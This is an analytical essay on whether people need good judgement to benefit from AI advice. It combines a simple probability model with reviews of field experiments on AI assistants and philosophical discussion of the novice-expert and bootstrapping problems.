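A person answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p. An AI answers the same questions and is right with probability q, independently of whether she is. When they agree, she keeps her answer. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and she adopts the AI's answer with probability h if it is right and f if it is wrong. The ratio h/f measures her discrimination. At 1 she can't tell right advice from wrong, and at 3 she is three times as likely to accept right advice as wrong.

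She loses a right answer when she was right, the AI was wrong and she switched, which happens with probability p(1 − q)f. She gains one when she was wrong, the AI was right and she switched, which has probability (1 − p)qh. Her accuracy after taking advice is therefore

new p = p(1 − (1 − q)f) + (1 − p)qh

and it rises when

[q/(1 − q)] × (h/f) > p/(1 − p).

Both sides of this condition are odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Her accuracy rises when the AI's odds, multiplied by her discrimination, exceed her own odds. Suppose also, generously, that she absorbs every answer she adopts, so the new p becomes her own level for the next set of questions.

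Let q be 0.7, and suppose that everyone discriminates equally well. If h equals f, everyone's accuracy settles at 0.70, the AI's own level. If h/f is 3, it settles at about 0.88, which is better than the AI alone. If h/f is 1/3, it settles at about 0.44, which is worse than tossing a coin. A ratio below 1 may sound perverse, but people who accept flattering answers and resist unwelcome ones could easily have it. (Bean and colleagues' participants would have had a ratio of about 1.2 if they took all their final answers from the LLM's suggestions.)

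None of these cases has a threshold in p. Each has a resting point, which people move towards whether they start above or below it. When h/f is 3, someone who starts at p = 0.55 gets better and someone who starts at p = 0.95 gets worse, which is the reverse of premise 3.

A threshold can appear only if people with better judgement are also better at telling right advice from wrong. For example, if h/f is 0.3 × o², where o is a person's own odds, p/(1 − p), the condition becomes 0.7 × o² > o. This holds when o is greater than about 1.43, or p greater than about 0.59. The table follows two people who start on either side of this threshold. It assumes that h and f add up to 1, so a person who can't tell right advice from wrong accepts half of all advice.

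| Sets of questions completed | Starts at 0.55 | Starts at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

The two people use the same AI, and at the start the stronger one answers only ten more questions in a hundred correctly. In the model, the weaker one's score keeps falling towards zero. This is unrealistic, because a real person who did worse than chance would probably notice at some point and stop listening to the AI.

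The square matters because a threshold needs discrimination to improve faster than in proportion to the person's own odds. If it improved exactly in proportion, either everyone would rise or everyone would fall. If it improved more slowly than that, there would again be a resting point. For example, if h/f were the square root of o, everyone would settle at about 0.84.

That condition is demanding, and people could plausibly fall short of it. On a yes-or-no question, judging the AI's answer amounts to answering the question again. Suppose the accountant thinks the question through again whenever the AI disagrees with her, and her second attempt is right with probability p, regardless of whether her first was right. She then accepts right advice with probability p and wrong advice with probability 1 − p, so h/f equals her odds. In that case everyone improves, however poor their judgement,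 as long as the AI is right more than half of the time. (If she repeats her original reasoning instead, she never switches and nothing changes.) Leong's observation that wiser people are better at recognising wise advice is therefore not enough to produce a threshold, because it also holds when everyone improves.

The best reason to expect faster improvement comes from premise 1. A person has to describe her situation as well as choose from the reply, and if good judgement helps with both, the effects multiply. Suppose that people who describe their situation better get better advice, so that the AI's odds are 1.2 × o, and that h/f is 0.6 × o. The product is 0.72 × o², which gives a threshold at a p of about 0.58. Neither effect alone would produce a threshold, because people would improve at every level if the AI's accuracy stayed at 0.7 or if everyone had a ratio of 1. A threshold is therefore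 more plausible for problems that a person must both frame and judge, as the accountant must, than for questions that are already fully stated.

A better AI lowers the threshold in this model. With h/f at 0.3 × o², raising q from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the threshold from 0.59 to about 0.45, and to about 0.27 when q is 0.9. But a better AI's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. If the coefficient fell from 0.3 to about 0.08 as q rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the threshold would still be about 0.59.

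Gao and Huang and Vishnoi generally find the opposite, that better AI raises the threshold. The results are compatible because they concern different effects of better advice. Such advice is safer to take, but it also gives a person less reason to learn and less practice.

### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

In the model, the AI's errors are independent of the person's. But LLMs learn from what people write, so a misconception that is common among people may also be common in LLMs' answers. Suppose the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 70%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 12% of the questions, and a person with perfect discrimination could reach 88%. If both are wrong on 25%, she can't get above 75%, because neither she nor the AI has the right answer to those questions.

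Shared errors also mean fewer disagreements, so the AI has less effect, good or bad. With h at 0.75 and f at 0.25, one set of questions takes the person from 60% to 76.5% if errors are independent, but only to 70% if both are wrong on a quarter of the questions. With h at 0.25 and f at 0.75, the person falls to 53.5% if errors are independent and stays at 60% if they are shared. When the AI is more accurate than the person, shared errors therefore make it easier for the person to avoid getting worse, but also reduce how much they can gain.

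They do harm when the person and the AI agree. In the model, agreement changes nothing, but real people become more confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. After two independent alarms, it is 83.1%. If the AI had only re-examined the doctor's evidence and reached the same view, the chance would still be 6.5%. Treating that second alarm as independent confirmation is called *correlation neglect*.

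Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI advice into the value of its new information minus a penalty for using the advice badly. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never be worse off with the AI, and would gain more from it the less she knew. But the penalty can exceed the value when people neglect correlation, treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose someone estimates a quantity by averaging ten equally reliable measurements, and the AI gives her the average of five, four of which she already has. If she treats all fifteen as separate, she counts four of them twice, and her expected squared error rises by about 2% despite the new measurement. If the AI's average covers ten measurements, eight of which she already has, her expected squared error falls by 10% even though she makes the same mistake.

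So for a given amount of overlap, there can be a threshold of ability below which the AI harms a careless user and above which it helps her. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to depend mainly on the subject and to stay roughly stable as AI improves, unless the AI gains access to new sources. The overlap looks high for the accountant's subject. The AI may have far more information about careers than she does, but its only information about her manager is what she has typed. If its answer matches her view that he has treated her unfairly, she has learned very little, but she may take the answer as independent confirmation.

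### Deferring to a better AI

An obvious objection to premise 3 is that people don't need any discrimination to benefit from an AI that knows better than they do, because they can copy it. In the model, copying means setting both h and f to 1, which immediately raises a person's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.70. The less accurate she was to begin with, the more she gains. This would refute premise 3 if the premise were about the accuracy of people's answers.

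But the premise is about judgement, and a person who has learned nothing from the answers she copied is back at 0.55 if the AI disappears. This does not show up in the model, which assumes that she absorbs every answer she adopts. If people keep only a tenth of each change, they move much more slowly, but the threshold stays where it was. If they keep nothing, they do not move in either direction, however good their discrimination. A person who copies probably keeps nothing, or only facts, because she never has to ask why the AI's answer was better than hers.

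A defender of copying can reply that this hardly matters if the AI is always available, since many people trust a good doctor for decades without learning any medicine. But copying works only if the adviser is better than the person. Copying an AI that is right 40% of the time would lower her chance of being right from 0.55 to 0.40, so she has to judge which advisers to trust and on what subjects. Johnson and colleagues count the willingness to defer to someone who knows better as part of wisdom, so on their account a person who defers for good reasons is already using some wisdom.

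This judgement may be easier to make than the many it replaces. The accountant has to be right only once to choose a reliable tax adviser, and she can then follow the advice on a thousand questions she could never have assessed herself. If this is all the judgement she needs, the threshold could be low, as Leong suspects. But she can defer only on the questions she asks, and when she requests a draft of her resignation letter, she isn't asking whether she should resign.

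## Who gains from AI advice and who loses

If there is a threshold of judgement, then giving the same AI to people of different ability should help everyone except those who started lowest. Several experiments allow this comparison, but none measured judgement directly. The researchers sorted people by their earlier work performance, their grades or their skill with AI, so the results bear on the threshold only as far as these measures correlate with judgement.

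### An AI adviser for small businesses

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), a study of 640 small business owners in Kenya who were recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Their businesses included food stalls, poultry farms and "cybershops", which sell printing and internet access.

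The researchers gave 322 of the owners, chosen at random, an adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 received links to standard business guides, which people in earlier studies rarely read. The adviser replied to each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to hear more about one. A short introduction warned owners with the adviser that its advice might be wrong, encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow, and told them to describe their situation in detail. A farmer, for example, would mention his two acres of sugarcane and the drought instead of just asking how to make more money. These owners therefore had more help with the early steps of premise 1 than most people who open a chatbot.

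Four surveys over the next two months covered revenue and profit. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on either. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16.

The researchers had planned to analyse owners separately by whether their businesses had performed below or above the median before the experiment. According to the version since published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made low performers do nearly 10% worse, while high performers may have done over 15% better because of it. After correction for multiple comparisons, the evidence for the high performers' gain is weak (p = 0.09). The evidence for the low performers' loss and for the gap between the groups is firmer (p = 0.02 for each). The experiment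 is therefore better evidence that the adviser harmed weaker businesses than that it helped stronger ones.

### Different choices from similar advice

The 2024 working paper attributed the gap to what the owners asked. Low performers asked about harder problems, such as a shoe shop close to bankruptcy, while high performers were more likely to ask how to expand a shop that was doing well. If that explanation is right, the result would be weak evidence about judgement, because good advice can't rescue every failing shop.

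The published version instead attributes the gap to which advice the owners chose to implement, not to their questions or the replies. The online appendix by Otis and colleagues supports the point about questions and replies. Among owners who used the adviser, the median low performer sent it nine messages and the median high performer sent eight. Both groups received a median of 15 suggestions, and the topics were much the same.

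High and low performers differed more in the changes they reported making to their businesses. Without the adviser, 41% of low performers mentioned discounts or advertising. Access to the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points, but produced no such rise among high performers. High performers with the adviser used more unusual words than those without it, which suggests that they made changes specific to their own trade. One found another source of power for his shop during blackouts, and another began repairing phones and televisions as well as selling them. A typical low performer reported little more than discounts, advertising and staff training.

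Otis and colleagues think that the adviser's suggestions were a mixture of good and bad. Any shop can cut its prices, but it may then simply earn less on each sale. Two owners can read the same list, and one gains by picking the suggestion that suits her business while the other loses by picking the discount. The outcome in the small model of taking advice depended on this same ability to tell good suggestions from bad.

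The evidence for this account is indirect, though. Discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business, because in the group without the adviser, high performers mentioned them more often than low performers (55% against 41%). And if the adviser harmed low performers, it did so even though they seem to have followed it less closely than high performers did. When describing their changes, high performers with access to the adviser were about ten percentage points more likely to mention the AI than those without it. The difference among low performers was about two points and may be due to chance. Words from the AI's answers also appeared more reliably in high performers' accounts.

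Money could also explain their choices. An owner with no savings can lower her prices, but she can't buy a stock of phones to repair. She may know which suggestion is best and still pick the discount because she can afford it. The working paper raises the possibility that owners lacked the skills or resources to act on good advice. Random assignment makes the owners with the adviser comparable to those without it, but low and high performers still differ in capital, location and luck as well as in judgement.

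The experiment also lasted only two months after the owners got the adviser, which may be too short for some changes to show results. It used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A current model might give fewer bad suggestions, so owners with poor judgement would have fewer bad ones to follow, but nobody has repeated the experiment with one.

### Why two averages cannot locate a threshold

Even if the low performers' choices did reflect poor judgement, the threshold need not lie at the median. The researchers chose the median only because it divides the sample into two equal groups, and many different patterns would produce the same two averages. The table illustrates some of these patterns with invented numbers. Each row gives the AI's effect on business results, in per cent, for owners ranked by their results before the experiment. In every row, the weaker half loses 10% on average and the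 stronger half gains 15%.

| Pattern | Weakest 10% | Next 20% | Next 20% | Next 20% | Strongest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change at the 30th percentile | −26.7 | −26.7 | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| Sudden change at the 70th percentile | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | +31.7 |
| Steady rise that crosses zero at the 45th percentile | −20 | −12.5 | −2.5 | +7.5 | +20 |
| Gains at the very bottom | +10 | −15 | −15 | +15 | +15 |

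The first three patterns are consistent with premise 3, but they differ in whether three or seven owners in ten fall below the threshold. The fourth contradicts the premise because the weakest owners gain. An experiment that reports only each half's average can't distinguish these patterns.

The median also depends on who took part. If the researchers had recruited only struggling shops, some of the owners they classed as low performers would have counted as high performers with the same judgement. To locate a threshold, researchers would have to estimate the effect at many levels of ability. Profits vary so much from month to month that 640 businesses are probably too few for this. Each of five groups would have about 64 owners with the adviser.

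### Experiments in which weaker users gained most

Most results before the Kenyan experiment showed the opposite pattern, with less skilled people gaining more from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied an assistant that helped technical-support agents and had learned from the conversations of the most successful ones. According to Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, the assistant passed those agents' practices on to novices, whose productivity rose most. Noy and Zhang (2023) had professionals write business documents with ChatGPT, and the less able writers gained more. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

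*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba that was large enough to divide people into smaller groups. It followed 5,940 first-year customer-service agents over four weeks in early 2024. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on Alibaba's own Qwen models. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and the agent could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

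Ni and colleagues sorted the agents into fifths by their customer ratings from before the experiment. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale in the lowest fifth, by 0.19 in the second and by 0.08 in the third. It had no clear effect in the fourth and lowered ratings by 0.28 in the top fifth. This is close to the reverse of premise 3, because the lowest-rated agents gained the most and the highest-rated agents did worse.

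Some of this may be *regression to the mean*. An agent can land in the lowest fifth because of a few weeks of angry customers, and her ratings will then tend to recover with or without an assistant. Lucky agents in the top fifth will tend to fall back. Only a comparison with agents who started in the same fifth and had no assistant removes this problem. There is reason to be careful here because the assistant's effect across all agents was only 0.04 points, about a twentieth of the effect in the lowest fifth.

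Ni and colleagues offer a separate explanation for the top agents' losses. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once. Top agents who used the assistant seem to have spent longer on other customers before returning to each chat, and they replied 8.6% more slowly overall. They didn't rely too much on the AI, since they used its suggestions in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth, and told the researchers that they were more sceptical of it. If this explanation is right, the best agents did worse because the tool interrupted a routine that already worked, and their judgement of its advice mattered little.

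The weaker agents' gain is also narrower than the ratings suggest. Their customers were happier, but just as many came back within three days with the same problem. The assistant didn't change Alibaba's rules, which limited what any agent could offer. It seems to have helped weaker agents be quick and pleasant without helping them solve more problems.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed the evidence from laboratory experiments and found that novices tend to gain most on simple tasks. They note that some of these gains may come from "passive pasting", in which workers hand in the AI's output unchanged. Copying helps the weakest workers most, as it did in the small model, so it narrows the gap between them and stronger workers even if nobody can tell good advice from bad.

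The evidence in the review is mixed for complex tasks. The review counts a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: how much knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on each other, and how much context it needs. By this standard, over 70% of the experiments used simple tasks. The finding that weaker users usually gain most may therefore partly reflect which tasks researchers find easy to test. The accountant's question about her job would score high on most of the four features.

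### Who has to check the output

Dang and Nguyen try to explain both kinds of result with one idea they call the *judgement burden*, the expertise a person needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output before she can benefit from it. Weaker users should gain most when the output is reliably good or someone else has checked it, because the AI supplies knowledge they lack. When the quality varies and users must check the output themselves, stronger users should gain most, because checking requires that same knowledge.

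In their own study, students received AI-made material that a teaching assistant they knew had already checked, and it was labelled as checked. The AI used the lecturer's slides and readings to make podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides for the second half of a first-year economics course at a British university in 2024/25. The first half of the course had no such material, and neither half had any the year before. Each year had 85 students.

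Dang and Nguyen compared how marks in the two halves changed between the years. The half with AI material gained 2.34 marks out of 50 relative to the other half, and about three quarters of this gain came from the weakest fifth of students. The share of students below 60%, a grade boundary that matters to many employers, fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the other half.

The number of students below the boundary fell from 20 to 9 in the half of the course with AI material and rose from 6 to 16 in the half without it. The reported effect is the difference between these changes, so nearly half of it comes from a decline in the part of the course without AI material. Dang and Nguyen interpret the result as protection from a decline that would otherwise have affected both halves. But students may also have moved revision time from the half without the material to the half with it, and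 the study can't rule this out.

Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that even a real gain wouldn't test the explanation. New podcasts and practice questions might help weak students whether or not anyone checks them. To test the explanation, researchers would need to give some students the checked material and others the same material unchecked. If the explanation is right, the unchecked material should help weak students less, or not at all.

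Without such a test, Dang and Nguyen's explanation has to be judged by how well it fits other people's experiments. It fits the Kenya results well, since the suggestions varied in quality and the owners had to choose. The Alibaba results are harder to fit, because the agents also chose whether to use each suggestion, and the weaker ones still gained. The explanation is consistent with this if the suggestions were reliably good, or if the company's rules kept a bad one from doing much damage. It doesn't explain the losses among the top agents, because it predicts only that strong users will gain little.

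The reasoning becomes circular if researchers conclude that the output was reliable because weaker users gained, or that it varied because they lost. They have to measure the quality of the advice separately from its effects, but in Kenya they inferred it largely from how the businesses did. An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants used AI for different tasks, comes closest to making this separation. On tasks within the AI's ability, it narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger consultants. On a task beyond its ability, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without. This shows that the same tool can help or harm similar people depending on how good its output is. As Dang and Nguyen report it, though, the experiment doesn't show that the weaker consultants suffered more from the bad output.

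I still expect the distinction to hold up in some form, since both of its parts are plausible and the Kenyan result is otherwise hard to reconcile with the others.

The accountant is in the same position as the Kenyan owners. The LLM gives her several suggestions of uneven quality, and no teaching assistant can check in advance whether a talk with her manager would go well.

### Skill at using AI

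If the user has to do the checking, the ability that matters may be narrower than good judgement in general. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, propose that it is *AI interaction competence*, the ability to tell an AI clearly what one wants, filter and verify its output, and improve the result over several rounds.

They tested this on 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers. The students had three days to learn how LLMs work, studying for at least three hours a day. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except LLMs. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

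Students gained no more from ChatGPT if they had high grades or already knew more about the subject, but they did gain more if they were skilled at using AI. Beginners gained the most if they had this skill, but much less if they lacked it. So a student could know little about a subject and still use AI well to learn it, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI can help people who start from a low level.

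The result depends on how Anand and Idan measured the skill, and their paper is inconsistent about this. They first list it among the things students rated themselves on before the experiment, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour instead. If it was a self-rating, it may partly reflect confidence. The students were also learning about LLMs, which may be easier for those who are good at using them, and the same skill might matter less in a course on contract law. Finally, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and 9 out of the group with it, so the students who took the exam were no longer divided purely at random.

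Anand and Idan can't say whether their skilled students asked better questions or were better at spotting bad answers. In the Kenyan experiment, however, low and high performers asked similar questions and got similar answers, so the difference in how much they gained seems to have come from how they filtered the answers. Otis and colleagues found no sign that owners who already used ChatGPT every week gained more from the adviser than the others, so experience with AI wasn't enough to make the advice more useful.

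Some of the beginners also received a concept map, an outline of the main topics and the order in which to study them. They scored 45% on average, compared with 38% for beginners who used ChatGPT without one. Their scores also varied less, and the map seemed to help most those who had little skill with AI. Another group studied for an extra hour a day and scored 37%, no better than the beginners who didn't. The results for the map are only weakly significant, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. If they hold up, they suggest that these students had trouble knowing what to ask next, and that a page of guidance could partly make up for this. Such a page is easy to write for a subject with a syllabus.

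None of this shows a threshold in the skill itself. Anand and Idan found that the benefit rises with skill, but a steady rise with no threshold would produce the same result. They also report that the least skilled gained little and in some cases may have lost, as premise 3 would predict, but they don't identify a skill level at which the loss turns into a gain.

### Forecasts and joint decisions

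Forecasting is a useful case because it takes judgement, but the answers can later be checked. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities or events with access to an LLM. One group had an assistant instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. A second had an assistant instructed to be overconfident and to ignore *base rates* (how often such things usually happen). A control group had an older, weaker model that offered no forecasts.

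Both of the stronger assistants made people's forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group's. The researchers found no consistent evidence that less skilled forecasters gained more, so on this task the AI did not clearly narrow or widen the gap between them and more skilled forecasters.

The deliberately flawed assistant also helped, which is surprising if people need good judgement to benefit, because its bad advice should have made many of them less accurate. Both assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo, so even the flawed one's overconfident answers may have contained facts and arguments that the participants lacked. One unusual question also strongly influenced the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by about 40% and the flawed one by a little under 30%, so the quality of the advice probably did matter, though six questions are too few to show by how much.

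*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

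This seems to support premise 3, because the people who made good use of the AI were already better than it at the task and may have known when to overrule it. But people who do worse than the AI can still do better than they did without it. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If she accepts three quarters of its right corrections and a quarter of its wrong ones, she will be right 84% of the time. The meta-analysis would count this as a loss because it is below the AI's 90%, but it is far above her original 55%.

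The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of them tested systems that classify or predict rather than chatbots that discuss a problem. Their results are also grouped by task rather than by person. Even on tasks where people beat the AI on average, that average includes participants who did much worse than the AI. If a person needs a minimum level of judgement before AI can correct their errors, this would have to show up in those participants' results.

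## The bootstrapping problem

Premise 4 is that the judgement a person needs to use an AI's corrections is of the same kind as the judgement she hoped to get from them. If so, the accountant seems stuck. She doubts her own judgement, so she asks an LLM whether to resign, but she has only that same judgement with which to assess the reply. Philosophers worried about this problem long before AI, and they disagree about how much judgement a learner must already have.

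### Plato and Aristotle

In Plato's *Meno* (W.R.M. Lamb's translation, 1924), Socrates and Meno fail to say what virtue is. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which a person can't inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what to look for. Meno's question about recognition is the most general form of the bootstrapping problem, since the accountant could have the right advice on her screen and not know it.

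Socrates replies with a demonstration. He draws a square with sides of two feet, which has an area of four square feet, and asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but when they draw that square, he counts sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet and gets nine. Then he admits that he doesn't know. Socrates considers this progress, because a boy who was sure of his answer would not have looked for another. Socrates then draws the diagonals, and the boy counts half-squares and agrees that a square whose sides are as long as the original square's diagonal has an area of eight square feet.

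Socrates leads the boy heavily, and the boy might never have thought of the diagonal by himself. But he could see that sixteen and nine are not eight. He knew what a right answer would have to do without knowing the answer, a possibility that the dilemma leaves out. Plato's explanation is that the immortal soul learned everything before birth and only has to remember it, though Socrates admits that he can't confidently assert most of this. The demonstration works without that explanation, but it depends on a question where wrong answers visibly fail. Meno had asked about virtue, where wrong answers may be harder to recognize.

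In Plato's *Charmides* (also translated by Lamb, 1927), Critias defines temperance as knowing what one knows and does not know, which is close to what psychologists now call metacognition. Socrates asks what good this would do a temperate man who wants to tell a doctor from an impostor. The man would have to examine what the person says and does about health and disease. Only someone who knows medicine can tell whether it is right, so he could not recognise a doctor unless he were one himself.

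If temperance did allow people to see who knew what, they could hand every matter to the right person and live without error. Daphne, the cardiologist in Johnson and colleagues' example, does something like this when she defers to her junior colleague. On Socrates' argument, she could have used her knowledge of medicine to judge whom to trust, but not her humility. He does suggest a smaller benefit, which is that a person with this knowledge of knowledge may learn other subjects more easily and may then be better at testing other people in them.

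The dialogue also hints that the argument goes too far. *The Argument from Benefit*, a chapter of commentary on the *Charmides*, points out that Critias had earlier passed Socrates off as a doctor, and that by this argument he couldn't have known whether Socrates was one. Yet Critias surely did know. People can often spot an impostor from non-medical evidence, such as where he trained or what he does all day.

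Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, requires less than Socrates does. A student needs good habits from his upbringing to profit from lectures about what is noble and just. He has to grasp that certain actions are good, but he can learn why later. Aristotle then quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranks the man who knows everything for himself first, the man who listens to good advice second, and the man who does neither last. The man who listens is a counterexample to the strictest reading of premise 4, because he can use wisdom from others that he lacks himself.

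In Book 10 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle argues that someone who lives by his emotions won't listen to an argument against them and wouldn't understand it if he did. He compares a student's soul to soil that needs working before it can feed a seed, and he relies on laws and early training to do this, since argument can't. But then somebody has to choose good laws. He criticises the sophists, who taught politics for a living, for thinking they could just collect the best laws, as if selecting them took no intelligence. An LLM's list of suggestions resembles such a collection. People who can already judge will find it useful, and Aristotle allows that others may become a little more intelligent by studying collections of laws.

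The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu face a modern version of this difficulty. They argue for research into moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to improve people's moral dispositions. But the people who need it must choose it, and a selfish man has little wish for a pill that would make him generous. Still, a pill that worked would require only one good decision. He could take it on one of his better days and stay generous afterwards, whereas a person who relies on advice has to recognise good advice every time. Other people could also choose for him, as Aristotle's lawgivers do, but then they need the judgement to choose well.

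### A novice between two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) took up the question from the *Charmides*. When two experts disagree, can a novice have good reason to believe one over the other while remaining a novice? Goldman's novice has no opinions on the subject, or none that he trusts. John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good.

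Goldman considers five kinds of evidence. The experts' arguments are the least accessible, because a novice usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. The novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which Goldman takes as a fallible sign of expertise. Quick, smooth replies are a less reliable sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them. They are even less reliable for an LLM, which can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection within seconds.

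The novice can also consider whether other experts agree, each expert's credentials and ratings by other experts, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before. He can use some of this evidence without knowing the subject. For example, a reader who knows no oncology can be warier of studies of new cancer drugs when drug companies sponsor them. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison in which 5% of such studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations.

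*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) describes two options for a layperson, who can assess the issue or assess the people who testify about it. Goldman chooses the second because experts know so much more about the issue. This is a real objection to premise 4, because picking a good adviser may take a different kind of judgement from the kind the adviser provides, as when someone who knows no law chooses a solicitor.

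Unlike Goldman's novice, many people who consult an AI don't know that they are novices. The accountant has a firm opinion about her manager, and she may rate an adviser by whether he shares it. Scientists also assess a colleague partly by comparing his opinions with their own, which Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls *calibration*. This works for scientists because their own opinions in the field are mostly sound. A person with poor judgement who uses this method will choose advisers who make the same mistakes she does.

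### Checking a gauge by its own readings

The accountant might ask the LLM whether it is reliable. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he was objecting to attempts to use reason to prove that reason is reliable.

Suppose she thinks the LLM is equally likely to be good, meaning right about employment law 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right half the time. She asks whether she can rely on it, and it says yes. If good and poor LLMs both say yes 95% of the time, the answer is no evidence of which kind she has, and she should still put the chance that it is good at 50%. If good ones say yes 95% of the time but poor ones only 80%, she can raise that chance to 54%.

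She then tries a test that looks more rigorous. She asks the LLM 20 questions about employment law, believes each answer, and so records 20 right answers out of 20. If she had independently confirmed that all 20 were right, the LLM would be about 127,000 times as likely to be good as poor, because a good LLM is 1.8 times as likely as a poor one to get each answer right, and 1.8 to the power of 20 is about 127,000. But she compared each answer only with itself, so she would have recorded 20 out of 20 for a poor LLM too, and the chance that this one is good is still 50%.

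The philosopher Jonathan Vogel made the same point in 2000 with a driver called Roxanne. She sees that her petrol gauge reads "full", concludes from this that the tank is full, and counts the match as a success for the gauge. After repeating this at other levels, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this *bootstrapping* and uses it against *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge, Roxanne's eyesight and her inference from many cases are all in fact reliable, so reliabilism implies that she now knows the gauge is reliable, which Vogel thinks is plainly false.

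Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the same trouble affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. Such a theory makes it too easy to know that the source is reliable. But requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it is worse, because they would have to establish its reliability with another source, then establish the reliability of that one, and so on until they ran out of sources. Ancient sceptics posed this as the *problem of the criterion*.

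William Alston argued that everyone relies on this kind of reasoning at some point. To test whether sense perception is reliable, a person collects beliefs she formed by looking and listening, then checks them by looking and listening again. Alston called this *epistemic circularity*. He thought such an argument could justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable, but he saw that it can't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, because people who gaze into crystal balls could defend their method in the same way. A later reply, *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that accepting his view has worse consequences than he thought.

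Someone who demands proof of an AI's reliability without trusting anything else is therefore demanding more than she has for her own eyesight. She doesn't need such proof, because Alston's circle concerns basic sources such as perception and memory, and neither a petrol gauge nor an LLM is one. Roxanne can fill the tank and see how much goes in. The accountant can look up some of the LLM's answers on a government website. If she checks five and all are right, the LLM is about 19 times as likely to be good as poor. If four are right, it is only about twice as likely, but even that is better evidence than her 20 out of 20, because these checks are genuine.

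Questioning an LLM can also reveal a fault that Roxanne's procedure never could. If the accountant asks the same question twice in different words and gets contradictory answers, at least one is wrong. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because an LLM can make the same mistake every time, so she needs another source to confirm that its advice is good.

### How much judgement is enough

Premise 4 is that the judgement a person needs and the judgement she seeks are of the same *kind*. This creates a vicious circle only if the *amount* needed also equals the amount sought, so that she must already have reached a level of judgement before she can use the advice that would take her there. A child needs words to learn more words from a dictionary, but she manages because she needs only the simpler ones.

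This is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose judgement is scored from 0 to 100, and advice can raise a person to level t only if her current level meets a minimum that depends on t. She always gets the most ambitious advice she can use. The table shows what happens under three rules for setting that minimum.

| Level needed to use advice that leads to level t | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
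|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.8t | 40 | 50 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| 10 + 0.8t | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 + 0.8t | 60 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 69.5 |

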